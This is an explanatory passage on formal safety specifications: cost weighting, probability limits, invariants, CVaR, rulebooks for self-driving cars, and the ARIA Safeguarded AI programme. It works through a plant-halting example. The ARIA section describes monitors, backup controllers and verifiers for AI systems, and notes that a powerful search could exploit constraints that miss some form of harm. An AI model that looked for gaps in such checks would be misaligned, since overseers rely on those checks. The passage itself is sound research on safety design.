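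The limit does imply a price for preventing an accident, though, even if nobody has discussed it. When the limit is 0.0005, lowering it slightly costs 703 for each accident avoided, on top of the 1,000 that the accident would have cost. The owner therefore pays 1,703 to prevent an accident.

The two methods respond differently when the cost of halting changes. Suppose it rises from 20 to 20 million, and the owner has priced an accident at a billion. An operator minimising the weighted total now always continues, because halting is worthwhile only while it costs less than about 11.1 million. With the limit of 0.0005, the operator still continues at 48% of warnings, but the implied price of an accident rises to about 1.8 billion. Under the invariant, the operator halts regardless of what halting costs.

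### A guaranteed worst case and a good average

A requirement can also combine a bound on an average with a limit that holds on every run. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) calls the search for policies that meet both "beyond worst-case synthesis". The policy must keep to a strict limit even if an opponent always picks the worst outcome, and it must also achieve a better average when the environment is random with known probabilities.

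They solve the problem for shortest path (the total cost until the run reaches its target) and mean payoff (the long-run average per step). For both measures, they show how to decide whether any finite-memory policy meets both thresholds and, if one does, how to construct it.

In the plant, halting at the first warning costs at most 21 in any run, while always continuing has no upper bound on its cost. A policy that continues at the first warning and halts at the second never costs more than 1,001 and costs 2.30 on average. It achieves 90 per cent of the possible saving, but it requires a record of whether there has already been a warning. If the worst-case limit is set anywhere from 21 to 1,000, only halting at the first warning meets it.

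An algorithm can find such policies by adding the running total to the state, deleting every action that might break the limit, and minimising the expected cost using only the remaining actions. As with budgets, the number of states grows with the size of the limit.

When costs are averaged over the long run, a policy can take risks and compensate for bad luck later. Suppose a machine costs 3 a day in slow mode. In fast mode it costs 1 on a good day and 10 on a bad day, and bad days have probability 0.1. The long-run average must not exceed 4, even if every fast day is bad. The operator can run the machine fast and follow each bad day with six slow ones. If every fast day is bad, each week costs 10 + 6 × 3 = 28, or 4 a day. With the stated probabilities, the average is 2.31, compared with 3 for using only slow mode. If the probabilities are wrong, the average changes but still does not exceed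 4.

### Averaging over the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average cost and the worst-case cost. It is the average cost of the highest-cost runs, which make up a preset share of all runs.

| Runs included | Always halt | Always continue |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 3 | 2.22 |
| Most expensive 10% | 21 | 13.2 |
| Most expensive 1% | 21 | 114 |
| Most expensive 0.1% | 21 | 1,001 |
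| Worst possible run | 21 | no limit |

Halting has the lower CVaR for any share below about 5.9 per cent. The 99% quantile of continuing was only 3 because a quantile ignores how high the costs beyond it are. CVaR includes those costs, so the corresponding figure in the table is 114.

For a share *q* and a random cost *C*, a standard formula is

CVaR = min over *t* of { *t* + E[max(0, *C* − *t*)] / *q* }.

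When *q* = 0.01, the best *t* for continuing is 3. The expected excess over 3 is 1.109, which divided by *q* is 110.9, so the CVaR is 3 + 110.9, or about 114. Calculating the excess in an MDP requires the total cost so far, so CVaR needs the same large tables as a budget.

A CVaR limit doesn't exclude accidents. For example, the continuing policy meets a limit of 150 on the most expensive 1% of runs. Dividing by *q* also magnifies errors in the model. If the model understates the probability of accidents, and its expected cost is 1 too low as a result, this CVaR is about 100 too low.

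### When harms have no common unit

So far, every cost in the plant has been in the same unit. If accidents injure people, a weighted total requires an exchange rate between injuries and money. The verdict depends on that rate, and at any finite rate, a large enough saving justifies a risk of injury. Each additional type of harm requires another rate, and people may disagree about what the rates should be.

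Separate limits on injuries, pollution and money let people state what they will accept without converting one into another. The exchange rate between them is left implicit, like the 1,703 in the plant. Leaving it implicit makes the limits easier to agree on, but people may not notice what they are giving up, and it may be impossible to meet all the limits at once.

An invariant that forbids accidents entirely can rule out every policy. If the plant's "halt" button fails once in 10,000 uses, every policy violates the invariant, so an algorithm that first excludes policies that can cause accidents returns none. Ranking the objectives avoids this, because an algorithm that first minimises the chance of an accident still selects halting, with an accident probability of 0.00001.

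But cost affects a ranking only when policies tie on accident probability. Suppose a second button costs a million per use and fails once in 10,001 uses instead of once in 10,000. A strict ranking selects the expensive button for an improvement too small to measure. The owner can prevent this by treating nearly equal probabilities as ties, but must then choose another threshold. Exact ties are common when many policies reduce the accident probability to 0, so a ranking works best when its first objective is an achievable invariant.

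### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Driving involves law, ethics and local custom, which often conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking method used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and each can have its own scale, such as the severity of an injury or the distance driven over a solid line. The priorities can leave some pairs of rules unranked.

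One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule it violates less. Comparing outcomes this way doesn't require converting between units of violation, such as metres and injuries. If an outcome is better on one rule and worse on another, and neither rule has priority, the rulebook may leave the two outcomes unranked.

Suppose a parked truck blocks a car's lane, and the car can pass safely only by crossing a solid line. If the rule about the line has priority over the rule about delay, the car waits behind the truck, however long the delay. The engineer has to anticipate this case and, for example, give a rule against blocking the road higher priority than the rule about the line.

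Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints, which matters when engineers adapt a car to another country. For instance, adding a lowest-priority rule can only affect how outcomes are ranked if the other rules leave them tied or unranked, while adding a highest-priority rule can reverse any earlier preference.

A rulebook ranks outcomes, but a policy can lead to many outcomes, so the engineer must also decide whether to compare policies by their worst cases, probabilities of violation or expected violations. If the rulebook is fully ranked and policies are compared by expected violations, the method in the first table applies, with one linear programme per rule. It also has the same weakness, since a tiny difference in the expected severity of injuries outweighs any difference in delay.

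### The guarantees sought by Dalrymple and ARIA

In December 2022, David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), who later directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, published an early proposal. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* conjectured that a set of conservative constraints could be enough to keep humanity safe, without a complete description of human values. Each constraint would be a measure that people can understand, with a maximum of 0. If all the measures were close to 0, humanity would very probably survive, and existing science would make it feasible to bring them there with high probability.

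Unlike in a weighted total, success on one measure cannot compensate for failure on another. The requirement is still less strict than an invariant, since "close to 0" and "with high probability" both allow some deviation. The constraints would do more than prevent human extinction. In the comments, davidad suggests that they could include a minimum of good outcomes, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living.

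Weights would still help in choosing among policies. An AI system would look for policies that do well under various weightings of people's preferences. A bargaining procedure would then select a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no alternative would benefit one person without making another worse off. Representatives of the people affected would review the result before deployment.

That suitable constraints exist is still a conjecture. The post gives no list of them, and davidad's optimism rests largely on early work by Critch and Garrabrant on defining boundaries mathematically. One commenter points out that a powerful search for permitted policies puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. If the measures miss some form of harm, the search may find a policy that causes it. In March 2024, davidad added a note that the ARIA thesis had made most of the draft outdated.

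The 2024 thesis requires its probability limit to hold for every plausible initial condition. Under the plant's continuing policy, the accident probability is 0.00111 from Running but 0.0111 from Warning. A limit of 0.002 therefore holds if every run starts in Running, but fails if a run might start in Warning. An average over starting states could still meet the limit if few runs start in Warning.

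The updated version of the thesis also relaxes the standard of proof to allow estimates that become correct only as computation increases without limit, as long as the method searches for worst cases. With this change, the programme covers Levels 7 to 9 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

Both this version and Ammann's thesis of May 2026 include the example of limiting harm relative to what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. Doing nothing always satisfies such a limit, so at least one policy is always permitted. But the amount of harm attributed to the AI system depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the plant keeps running unless someone presses "halt", an AI operator that ignores every warning adds no harm, although accidents still occur with probability 0.00111. If the plant stops by default, that entire probability counts as harm by the AI system.

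Such a limit also requires the world model to include more than outcome rates. Suppose 10 per cent of patients die without a treatment and 2 per cent die with it. These rates don't show how many of the patients who die with the treatment would have survived without it. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so without a causal model, the lowest upper limit that can be guaranteed is 2 per cent of all patients.

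The 2024 thesis also proposes a backup policy for when the verifier can't show that the main policy is safe. The backup would have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations but perform worse at the task. Ammann's version has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and the proof covers all three together. This lets a system aim for low costs most of the time without relying on the main controller for safety.

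The programme has since changed what it funds. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the capabilities a dedicated team was meant to develop. According to Ammann, the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to verification tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems, such as power grids, over the open internet.

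An invariant works well for a firewall, such as never passing on a message that its rules prohibit, because it needs neither probabilities nor costs. People will still have to choose risk limits and trade-offs for the physical systems that Ammann hopes to verify later. Ammann wants the people affected to have a say, and the programme includes research on how groups can agree on these choices when their preferences are only partly known.
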